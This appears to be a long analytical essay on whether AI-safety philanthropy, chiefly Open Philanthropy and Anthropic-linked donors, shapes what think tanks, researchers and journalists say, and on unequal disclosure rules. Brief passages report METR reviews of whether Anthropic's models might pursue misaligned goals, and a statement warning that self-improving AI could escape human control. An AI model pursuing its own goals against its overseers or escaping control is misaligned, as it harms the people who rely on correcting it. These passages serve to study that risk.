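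The amounts could also rise or fall sharply. Nan Ransohoff, who works on philanthropic projects at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion. Ransohoff thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and the donors gave faster. A crash would reduce giving, and TNW warns that the budget for checking AI would then shrink just as the case for checking it grew stronger. The case might not grow stronger, because a crash might also slow the development of dangerous models. But a company short of money may well cut its own safety work first, which would be a bad time for outside researchers to lose their funding too.

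Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defends philanthropic funding by arguing that governments move too slowly and that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He is right that most of the money so far came from Facebook, but that claim will be harder to defend if more of the organisation's donors make their fortunes at Anthropic. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to know how much they will give to groups that might slow the company down.

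## Do grantees say what their donors want?

A grantee might say what a donor wants for three reasons. The donor may give instructions, such as asking for a particular conclusion. The grantee may guess what will please the donor and lean that way without being asked. Or there may be a selection effect, in which the donor funds people who already agree and everyone else has to look for money elsewhere.

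A contract that guarantees independence would stop most instructions from donors, but it wouldn't do much for a researcher who worries about the next grant. Donors' choices about whom to fund would also still affect the debate, even if every grantee were perfectly honest. Suppose five AI policy researchers fear extinction and five think the fear is exaggerated. If a donor pays for each worried researcher to hire four people with similar views, there will be 25 worried researchers and still only five sceptics. A legislator who consults the experts will then be more likely to hear that extinction is a serious risk, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe.

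| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Emails, grant terms or former employees' accounts of a donor asking for a conclusion | Grantees publish results that weaken the donor's case |
| Guessing | Grantees' views shift after a grant, or they criticise the donor only once the money has ended | Grantees who need the next grant still criticise the donor |
| Selection effect | Grantees held the same views before the grant, and applicants with other views got nothing | The donor funds people who disagree with it |

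The selection effect is the easiest of these to believe, but it is among the hardest to measure because Open Philanthropy published its grants and not its refusals. It did stop funding some groups, such as the Center for AI Safety in 2023, but an exit grant doesn't show whether the group's opinions affected the decision.

Donors also often choose a grantee's topic but not its conclusions. When RAND took money to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, it agreed to work on those tests rather than on biased hiring software. Critics such as Deborah Raji can reasonably object to that choice of topic even if RAND is free to report whatever it finds.

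### Corporate gifts and comments to regulators

The best evidence that gifts affect what nonprofits tell a government comes from corporate giving. US law requires federal agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider public comments on them. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economists Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from foundations linked to America's largest companies. Their data include 11,531 nonprofits that received at least one such gift and commented on at least one rule.

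They first looked at whether a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. This was rare, happening in about 175 of every 100,000 possible combinations of a company, a nonprofit and a year. A gift from the company to the nonprofit in the same year or the year before was associated with about 133 more cases per 100,000, an increase of 76%.

The economists compared each pair of organisations with itself in other years, so a permanent shared interest can't explain the increase, even where a drug company gives to health charities and both naturally comment on health rules. In a stricter version of the comparison, which also allowed for changes in how active each organisation was from year to year, the increase was 46%. In this version, gifts made the year after the comments showed no link to them, so companies don't seem to have been rewarding nonprofits afterwards.

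The evidence that gifts change what nonprofits say is weaker. The economists used software to compare the wording of comments, and found that a nonprofit's comment was more similar to a company's after a recent gift than was usual for the same pair. The difference was about 6% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores normally vary, and it only just reached the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. They also scored how negative each comment was towards the rule, and found no consistent relationship between gifts and whether the company and nonprofit were equally negative. The economists took this as a sign that comments with similar wording didn't take opposite positions. That is a fair reading, but the scores are not evidence that the two sides moved closer together either.

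Regulators did seem to pay attention. When one of a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's published discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that normally name commenters also cited the company 33% more often in these cases. The economists measured the discussion that accompanies a rule, not the binding text, so the results show that companies got a better hearing but not whether the rules themselves changed.

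Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. On the "comments-for-sale" view, nonprofits change what they say in return for money, whether they are told what to say or guess what the donor wants. On the "comments facilitation" view, a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it and pays them to speak up, which is a selection effect. The economists think the timing makes this more innocent explanation less likely, because a company would have to find a nonprofit just when the two happened to agree more than usual. One of their examples also looks like something other than selection. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, supposedly with no strings attached, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the donation it described the evidence as unclear.

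Some of this applies to foundations too. A nonprofit that wants another grant has the same reason to please a sincere billionaire as it does to please a soft-drink company. The temptation may even be greater with a foundation, because many corporate gifts are small enough that a think tank could survive losing the donor. Bank of America gave $150,000 to one housing nonprofit that later took the bank's side on a mortgage rule, while Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million to launch.

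The harm also depends on secrecy, so a foundation that publishes its grants looks much better. The economists argue that a regulator who doesn't know about a gift mistakes the nonprofit's comment for independent support, which can happen even when the nonprofit is sincere. Chicago Booth, the business school, quotes them as calling corporate charitable grants "virtually undetectable" to citizens and civil servants without access to detailed data, whereas an official could look up who funded CSET.

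The method is hard to apply to Open Philanthropy because it relies on comparing years with and without corporate gifts. CSET had Open Philanthropy's money from its first day, so there are no earlier years to compare. RAND existed for decades before it received large gifts from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but by then its new president was Jason Matheny, whose views Open Philanthropy already liked. A change in RAND's work could therefore come from the money, the new president or the arrival of ChatGPT.

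Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant pages that it wanted to inform policy, so there is little point in asking whether it had a political purpose. The purpose of corporate giving is less clear. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, so most of it probably isn't. We still don't know whether Open Philanthropy's grantees would have said anything different without its funding.

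### An audit of the footnotes

Nobody seems to have run a test like this on AI donors. The closest substitute is *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), an audit by a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI risk debate it. The audit examined a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI on whether developers should let anyone download the most capable AI models. The paper gave biological weapons as one reason for caution, so 1a3orn followed every citation on that subject, looking for the original evidence.

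1a3orn looked for two conditions that must both hold for a model to add danger. The model must give people help that they couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and the lack of that help must be a serious obstacle. A model that explains the theory makes little difference if the hard part is practical.

The citations were weak evidence. 1a3orn thought the best of them were statements by Anthropic, but Anthropic hadn't published the data behind them. One overview article left open whether chatbots taught dangerous subjects any better than search engines did. In the experiment that policy papers cited most often, students without scientific training questioned chatbots, but there was no comparison group that used only a search engine. A later experiment by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, also lacked such a group.

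Open Philanthropy had funded much of this chain. By 1a3orn's count, it had given SecureBio about $1.4 million, the overview's author $77,000, and the Centre for the Governance of AI at least $5 million. 1a3orn suggested that either Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know the answer and its grantees unluckily left out the control group, or it got what it wanted, science "good enough to include in a policy paper as a footnote". 1a3orn allowed that the truth might be in between.

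The criticism of the evidence was right, and one of SecureBio's researchers largely accepted it in the replies. The researcher agreed that a comparison group using a search engine would have made the work much more rigorous, and that without one the paper couldn't show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk. The team had considered one and decided against it. The researcher still thought that more capable models would be dangerous, because they would act as cheap expert tutors, not just sources of facts.

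1a3orn was less fair to the policy paper, which did not propose banning the models that existed in 2023. Its authors said in a footnote that they weren't claiming those models were already too risky. Several people pointed this out, and 1a3orn made the essay's ending more tentative in response to criticism.

The replies also contain one of the few first-hand accounts of how the donor behaved. Someone who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could remember it asking for only one specific piece of work, a set of case studies on standards that Holden Karnofsky had initiated. This person guessed that Open Philanthropy hadn't asked its grantees to study open models and biology, and that researchers had picked the subject because their community found it exciting. One employee of one grantee can't speak for the rest, but this account is better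 evidence than a list of grants about whether Open Philanthropy gave grantees instructions.

1a3orn also noticed that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher there had argued, in a paper 1a3orn praised, that the practical work of making a biological weapon is a far bigger obstacle than the knowledge. The donor had therefore supported an institution that produced an argument against the donor's own worry. But 1a3orn could find no mention of the paper on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the institute's own website. If the paper did go unmentioned, the community ignored an inconvenient argument that nobody had tried to stop, which fits a shared outlook much better than orders from a funder.

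The audit also lacks a control group, the same flaw 1a3orn found in the experiments. To show that Open Philanthropy's money made the papers worse, 1a3orn would have to compare them with papers on the same subject by people who had never received any. Weak experiments were common in the rush to study chatbots in 2023, and researchers without Open Philanthropy's money may have left out control groups just as often.

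A funder still has some responsibility for what it pays for. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the audit, pointed out that both of 1a3orn's explanations reflect badly on Open Philanthropy, which either oversaw its grantees poorly or paid for propaganda. The commenter wasn't sure the charge was true, but thought effective altruists shouldn't stay silent about it.

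### RAND's controlled experiment

In January 2024 RAND published the kind of experiment that 1a3orn had found missing. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play attackers and write plans. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts then scored how feasible each plan was.

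The models made no statistically significant difference. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher on a nine-point scale than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. None of the plans was workable, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The study's main comparison had only 12 teams, and Walsh (2024) cautioned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the same differences in score might have been statistically significant with many more participants. This is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that the models were harmless. But scores were lower with one of the two models, so a larger study with the same averages would have given little support to people who wanted to show that chatbots helped.

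RAND is a useful test of whether donors buy conclusions because it had a lot to lose. In the previous year it had taken large gifts from Open Philanthropy, including one for biosecurity, and had helped draft an executive order covering biological risks from AI. Whether or not any of that money paid for the experiment, a think tank that wanted to please this donor could have quietly dropped the result, but RAND published it. The SecureBio researcher who answered 1a3orn had already said that more rigorous work was coming from RAND, so people in the donor's circle knew about the research and seem to have welcomed it.

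One result can't rule out gentler pressure elsewhere, and this one was fairly easy for the donor to accept. Open Philanthropy was mainly worried about future models, so a null result for the models of 2023 didn't undermine its main argument. From 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released some new models with extra safeguards because their evaluations could no longer rule out significant help to novices. The donor's worry was therefore more reasonable than the papers in 1a3orn's audit could show, although this doesn't make those papers any better.

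### Grantees who attack Anthropic

Some people Moskovitz has funded have publicly criticized Anthropic, even though doing so could reduce the value of the shares he bought in the company, which are worth billions. They were among the scientists, lawyers and technologists who published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when criticism could be especially damaging. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself after warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

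The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, according to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026). The signers include Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The centre called it a "rare coalition" in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin, the centre also complained that Anthropic had dropped in February its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

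Since its exit grant ran out, the centre has had no known funding from Moskovitz to lose, so its campaign does not prove that current grantees feel free to oppose their donors. If grantees guess what donors want and speak accordingly, they should speak more freely after the money stops, and the campaign is consistent with that.

A much better example is Geoffrey Irving, co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, who also signed. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder, so few people in the field had more to lose by offending Moskovitz. Another signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn also invested in Anthropic. Irving and Tegmark signed as individuals, but that would probably not matter to a donor who punished disloyalty.

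METR, which tests AI models, has made more technical criticisms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

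METR then published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

These reviews are weak evidence about Moskovitz's grantees, because METR may barely be one. It doesn't appear among Good Ventures' large recent grants. The best-known gift to METR, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that TED brings together. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The reviews do count against Kevin Bass's theory that evaluators have to flatter Anthropic to survive.

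Anthropic has more power over METR than any donor does, because it decides what METR can see and publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them.

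Friendship may also influence what grantees say. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Both points are fair, but neither has much to do with grants, and METR's staff would have the same friends without Moskovitz's donations. In METR's favour, it disclosed the ties itself, and it published its harshest review a month after Gyges wrote.

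Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the public break with Anthropic is recent. For most of its five years, the company counted people who work on AI safety among its closest allies. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters, including a researcher who had quit in September. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

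Money may partly explain why Anthropic's old allies took so long to criticize it, since anyone who hoped for a grant from an Anthropic shareholder had a reason to be polite. But Anthropic also changed in 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause and sold investors on the kind of self-improving AI that it had warned about. Its old allies didn't need a financial reason to be angry about that, and most of them still had the same donors.

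All this is evidence against the charge that donors bought their grantees' loyalty, at least if loyalty means protecting the donors' investments. But it hardly shows that grantees and donors hold different beliefs. Moskovitz wants Anthropic to slow down, so Irving could attack the company for racing and still agree with the man who funds his laboratory. People who believe that AI might kill everyone can be expected to criticise a company that builds it, whoever owns the shares. A grantee that kept its funding after loudly arguing that existential risk was tiny would be better evidence that the donors tolerate real disagreement.

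There are a few such cases. RAND's null result is one, though it was about a narrow question. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest to find arguments that might change its mind about AI. Both first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to essays that gave reasons to worry less. One argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon, and the other criticised a popular argument that AI would suddenly become uncontrollable. This is more than most donors do to hear from their critics, but a prize pays for one essay and doesn't give a sceptic a salary, an office or colleagues.

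### Universities and a shared culture

The donors' academic grants mostly go to people who already share their concerns. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Its head, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had publicly warned about advanced AI before the grant, so his concern can't have come from the money. The grant let him hire people, train students and establish a permanent center for work on his concerns at a leading university. It didn't give the donors control of the university, where Raji, one of their sharpest critics, also works.

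Open Philanthropy also tried to reach students through its University Organizer Fellowship, which paid people to run campus groups, including ones on effective altruism and AI risk. A student who joins such a group may later apply for a research programme, then a fellowship, then a job at a think tank, and Open Philanthropy may pay for much of this.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give the fullest academic account of the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today) and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a network of people who share values and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They examine how this community works through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts,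 safety research and prize competitions. In their view, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and members then carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

Shared background and self-selection explain 1a3orn's footnotes better than a conspiracy would. If researchers meet in the same student groups, read the same forums and apply to the same funder, they will tend to find the same questions interesting and the same papers convincing. They may cite one another without checking very hard, because the conclusion already seems right. At each stage, people who find the argument for existential risk unconvincing are more likely to leave, so those who remain increasingly agree. They can hold these views sincerely, without any donor telling them what to think.

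Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works, but they don't measure what its members would have believed without the money. Many academic fields also recruit believers. Climate science mostly attracts people who think climate change is important, and that isn't a reason to think the science is false. But a climate scientist whom one agency turns down can usually try others, while AI safety depended heavily on one couple for much of its history. That gave a few grant officers unusual power over which ideas could be pursued.

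The community's culture is also not uniform. 1a3orn published the attack on Open Philanthropy's grantees on one of the community's own forums, and several commenters agreed with large parts of it. Members now disagree openly about whether Anthropic is the most responsible AI company or the most dangerous.

Donors could find out how much their programmes change people's minds. Popular fellowships have more good applicants than places. If a fellowship chose at random among applicants who passed a minimum standard, and surveyed them all a few years later, the difference in opinion between those accepted and those rejected would measure the programme's effect. If the two groups had the same opinions, the programme would mostly be helping people act on views they already held.

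### Paying for journalism

The same questions apply to newsrooms. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters while they spend most of a year at established news organisations, and it also publishes Transformer. Bass and the Foundation for Freedom Online both object that this kind of funding produces alarming stories.

Tarbell's rules give its donors no say over what its journalists write. The news organisations that host the fellows assign and edit their stories, which makes it harder still for donors to dictate coverage. An editor at a national broadcaster has little reason to run a bad story to please Moskovitz.

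The rule can't remove the selection effect. A grant that pays for AI reporters will lead to more stories about AI, and the donors would regard that as a success even if many of the stories were sceptical. The choice of fellows matters more. If applicants who take existential risk seriously are more likely to hear about the programme or complete it, readers will see more stories about extinction and fewer about subjects such as bias in hiring. The journalists do cover some subjects that interest the donor. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, for example, covers the danger that Open Philanthropy's grantees were studying in 2023, and quotes a researcher who expects AI agents to run specialised biology software for users. But biorisk is also an important subject, and many reporters with no connection to Tarbell cover it.

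These journalists' published work is better evidence of their independence than their funding is. Transformer's reporting on Humans First helped a critic of the donors' circle, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Transformer works as the movement's publicity office. But the Center for AI Safety, whose staff created Humans First, was no longer a grantee. A harder test is how Transformer covers Coefficient Giving itself, including whether it presses Moskovitz to name the nonprofit that holds his Anthropic shares.

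Disclosure is easier to improve. NBC News has stated in a fellow's author biography that Tarbell supports the fellow's work. That is good practice, but a reader who has never heard of Tarbell learns little from it. David Skaggs made a similar complaint about Horizon fellows in Congress. Adding a sentence about Tarbell's main funders to the end of fellows' stories about AI policy would fix most of the problem.

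Outsiders could also test the critics' claim. They could compare fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same technology desks, and count how often each group writes about extinction, quotes people the donors fund, or reports criticism of the donors. Bass and the Foundation for Freedom Online haven't done this, and their case depends mostly on who funds whom.

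## Why was this money easier to trace than industry money?

Most of the evidence against Open Philanthropy came from its own disclosures. It published its grants in a public database, usually with the reason for each one, and Good Ventures' tax returns also had to list the grants it paid for. No law requires technology companies or venture capital firms to disclose their gifts to think tanks in this way. Critics could therefore add up most of the philanthropists' grants from a website, but they had no comparable list for the industry.

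### What each kind of donor has to disclose

US disclosure rules depend mostly on the funder's legal form, not on the money's purpose. The same $1 million for research on AI licensing could be listed by name in a public tax return, included only in a larger total, or not disclosed at all.

| Vehicle | What the public can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary grant database | Whatever the donor chooses, often the recipient, sum, date and purpose | Anything the donor leaves out |
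| Private foundation (Form 990-PF) | Every grant, the main donors and the investments, often a year or more late | The reasons for a grant, beyond a short phrase |
| Charity (Form 990) | Total income, and larger grants to other organisations | Donors' names |
| Donor-advised fund | Grants that the fund's sponsor made, in the sponsor's own Form 990 | Which donor asked for each grant |
| 501(c)(4) | Total income and spending, and larger grants to other organisations | Most donors' names |
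| Super PAC | Donors of more than $200, and payments, several times a year | The people behind a company or nonprofit that donates |
| Company's lobbying report | Spending each quarter, lobbyists' names, issues and bills | Which officials the lobbyists met and what they asked for |
| Company's gift to a think tank | Nothing, unless one of them publishes it | The sum, the date and any conditions |
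| Venture fund | The fund's size and managers, in filings with securities regulators | Most of its investors, and any holdings it has not announced |

Moskovitz and Tuna could have given more privately. Many rich donors give through a limited liability company, which files no public return, or through a donor-advised fund. With a donor-advised fund, the donor puts money into an account at a charity, often one with links to a large investment firm, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. A quarter of all individual giving in the United States now goes to donor-advised funds, according to *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (Simani, 2026).

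Some of these donors publish excellent databases anyway. The trade publication Inside Philanthropy praises those of Steve and Connie Ballmer and of MacKenzie Scott, but adds that outsiders can't know whether they are complete, because there are no foundation tax returns to compare them with. Good Ventures has to file returns, so readers can compare them with Open Philanthropy's database and look for missing grants. This makes the database much more trustworthy than a donor's word.

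Lobbying reports, unlike grant pages, list the bills that a company's lobbyists worked on. But they cover only contact with officials and the preparation for it, so a company that gives $1 million to a think tank whose scholars oppose licensing can normally leave the gift out.

### Following a grant to RAND

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million, to be spent as Jason Matheny saw fit. According to a page on the Good Ventures website, he divided the money among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new research centre on China, and a fund for research to inform policymakers. The page also names Luke Muehlhauser as the Open Philanthropy officer who recommended the gift.

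Politico reported in the same month that Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. From those two pages, a reader could connect a sum of money, a think tank that had helped draft an executive order, and a director of a company the order affected. The grant page should have mentioned the board seat but didn't. Open Philanthropy had done better in 2017, when it disclosed Holden Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's researchers alongside its grant to the company. Open Philanthropy did publish Muehlhauser's name, though, so anyone could look him up.

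Senator Ted Cruz's staff relied on the same kind of page for his September 2024 letter about RAND's part in the order. The footnote for Open Philanthropy's $16 million to RAND cites two of Open Philanthropy's own grant pages, one of them for this gift. Other footnotes cite Anthropic's announcement of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and a Horizon page listing Matheny as a board member. Apart from Politico's articles, most of the letter's evidence about Matheny's and RAND's ties came from the organisations Cruz accused.

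Good Ventures' tax return would have come too late for Cruz. The foundation's financial year ends in June, so a payment made in October 2023 would appear in the return due in November 2024, or in May 2025 with the usual extension. Without the voluntarily published page, Cruz could have learned of the larger of the two gifts only from the press or by asking RAND.

His staff still made mistakes with these records. The letter to Matheny calls him one of the trust's five members, based on a year-old announcement, but he had left the trust nine months earlier. The letter also never mentions Muehlhauser, though his name was on a page it cites and his board seat was a closer tie to Anthropic than Matheny's brief time as a trustee.

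Critics could read Open Philanthropy's opinions as well as its figures. On its page for a later $2.5 million gift to RAND, it praised Matheny's past work on technology and security, including his time in the White House. A company that admired a former official for the same reason would be unlikely to publish that opinion beside the amount it gave.

### Following a venture firm's money

Money from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz is just as easy to trace at first. Its gifts to the super PAC Leading the Future are on record because super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, published in the spring of 2026, names the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the backers. Transformer also found that Leading the Future had disclosed all its donors.

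Industry money becomes hard to trace when Leading the Future passes it to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for the kind of federal rules that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz prefer. According to Transformer, the group almost certainly has other donors, but it doesn't have to name them. If it pays for an advertisement or a policy paper, a reader can't tell how much of the money came from Andreessen Horowitz, a chipmaker or somebody with no stake in AI.

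Even the super PAC's records have gaps. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the elections. As a government contractor, the AI search company Perplexity may not spend on federal elections, but a separate entity called Perplex AI gave $100,000. By October 2026 Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. Delaware doesn't require corporations to publish their owners' names, so readers may learn almost nothing from a new company's name in a filing.

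Elections are also the part of politics where US law requires the most disclosure. If Andreessen Horowitz gave money directly to a think tank for work on AI, the firm would not have to report the gift, and the think tank could withhold the firm's name. Some think tanks choose to publish lists of donors. Gifts made through a company's own foundation, however, must be disclosed, which is why Bertrand and colleagues could study corporate gifts.

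Jordan Schachtel, who accused Humans First of hiding its backers, advises Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI and does not disclose its donors. This doesn't make him wrong about Humans First, but his critics can't look up who funds Innovation Council Action the way he could look up Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety.

### How unequal disclosure distorts the comparison

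Suppose that a group of philanthropists spends $10 million on AI policy and discloses all of it, while a group of companies spends $100 million and discloses a tenth. A researcher who adds up the public figures will conclude that each group spent $10 million, when the companies spent ten times that.

The error carries over to judgments about influence. If every dollar had the same effect, the philanthropists would be responsible for about 9% of the total effect, but the researcher would put it at 50%. The share of industry money that stays hidden could be much smaller or larger than in the example, and nobody can properly correct the public figures without knowing that share.

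Unequal disclosure also affects what critics can prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show intent, and Open Philanthropy published its intentions for CSET and OpenAI on its website. A company with the same aims would more likely put them in an internal email, which outsiders see only if somebody leaks it or a court demands it. A reporter who suspected a foundation and a company equally would therefore finish the story about the foundation first.

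None of this makes a disclosed grant smaller or its effects less important. Deborah Raji's complaint that the donors drew Congress's attention away from present harms doesn't depend on how much companies spent, and Politico's evidence about Jeff Alstott's licensing plan came from an email, not a grant page. The bias matters most when critics call the donors' influence unusual or dominant, because those claims depend on a comparison with other funders. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk is useful, but an equally thorough map of groups that take AI companies' money would be much harder to make.

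### What Open Philanthropy stopped publishing

Open Philanthropy was never fully transparent, and it has become less so. In its early years, it thought transparency had significant drawbacks but was worthwhile, partly because writing for the public improved its thinking. Until 2016 it generally published an in-depth account of each grant, as it explained in *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*.

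It gave up that practice in September 2016, a year after it began to fund AI safety. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the grants had become harder to justify to a general audience. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI as a cause for philanthropists, and still thought they gave only a broad outline of the argument. General readers offered few helpful criticisms, so he relied mainly on specialists for feedback.

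His other reasons were political. Too much detail about a policy grant could help opponents anticipate what the grantee would do, and some opponents might harass Open Philanthropy. He gave AI as an example of a subject on which some people would consider its staff alarmists. The database would still normally show a grant's date, amount and recipient, but in rare cases Open Philanthropy would delay publishing even these details until it had a good way to explain the grant in public.

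Karnofsky was candid about the change, and planned to use the word "transparency" less because it suggested completeness. But the public has its strongest claim to know about grants meant to affect a contested policy, and those were among the grants he was most willing to delay disclosing. The public includes the policy's opponents, and a donor who keeps a grant quiet so that they can't prepare gains an advantage in a political dispute, though companies and campaign groups do this all the time.

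Open Philanthropy reduced its disclosure further in 2023, when it stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from older pages, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*. It still published "almost all" its grants at that time, with exceptions for safety, privacy and contentious political work. It also let some grantees review the wording of their pages before publication, so those pages are the donor's account rather than an independent one.

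The summaries ended in mid-2025. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that its databases now include the "vast majority" of grants and that most entries appear within a few months. This slightly weaker wording may not mean that more grants are left out. The loss of the summaries is more serious, because Muehlhauser's name appeared in one, while a reader looking up a grant made in 2026 may find the recipient and the amount but not who recommended it.

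Few donors of Open Philanthropy's size tell the public as much about their grants. It often listed sums to the dollar, such as $2,077,350 to New York University for a test of how well AI agents carry out cyber operations. Other grantmakers in the effective altruism movement were similarly open and also found disclosure burdensome. EA Funds, which makes grants from many donors' contributions, set up a public database to be more accountable, but gave up fuller reports on its reasoning because they took too long to write.

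Open Philanthropy's database was less helpful to someone who started with the grantee. Once Horizon was paying its fellows itself, a legislator who wanted to know who funded a fellow might not find the donor's name in Horizon's Form 990, because charities can withhold donors' names. The legislator would have to know to look in the database instead. David Skaggs's complaint that the arrangement masked the fellows' ties therefore overstated the difficulty for a reporter with time to search, but it was reasonable for a busy congressional office.

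### Public First Action's unnamed donors

AI safety groups can be more secretive than the industry when they move into elections. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, has one super PAC for Republican candidates, one for Democrats and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's $80 million total at the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of it. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, although its super PACs have to name theirs.

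In the spring, Transformer criticised Public First Action for not disclosing who funded its super PACs. It noted that the group had passed them at least $5.5 million, and that Anthropic, the group's only publicly known donor, had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom voters could not identify. Transformer called this ironic, since the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. It also compared the group unfavourably with its main opponent, Leading the Future, which named its donors. At the time, no other AI group of Public First Action's type was passing money to super PACs.

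Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The arrangement is common in Washington, but that is a weak excuse for a group that wants AI companies to be more open than the law now requires.

Other supporters have given under their own names. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a $1 million donor to the network. For *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) interviewed Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor and effective altruist, who explained why he was giving to candidates of both parties. Curi also reports that Guardrails Alliance, another safety group, had raised a combined $11.7 million through its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Only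 the super PAC has to disclose its donors publicly.

Nobody has shown that Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving gave money to Public First Action. But outsiders can't rule it out because the group doesn't disclose its donors, and that gives it little reason to object when people speculate.

### The condition on Anthropic's gift

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February. It named the sum and the group's legal form, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organisations, but did not mention that the group could not use the money for federal elections. Bloomberg Government's headline that day, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described the gift as money for candidates, and many other outlets made the same assumption.

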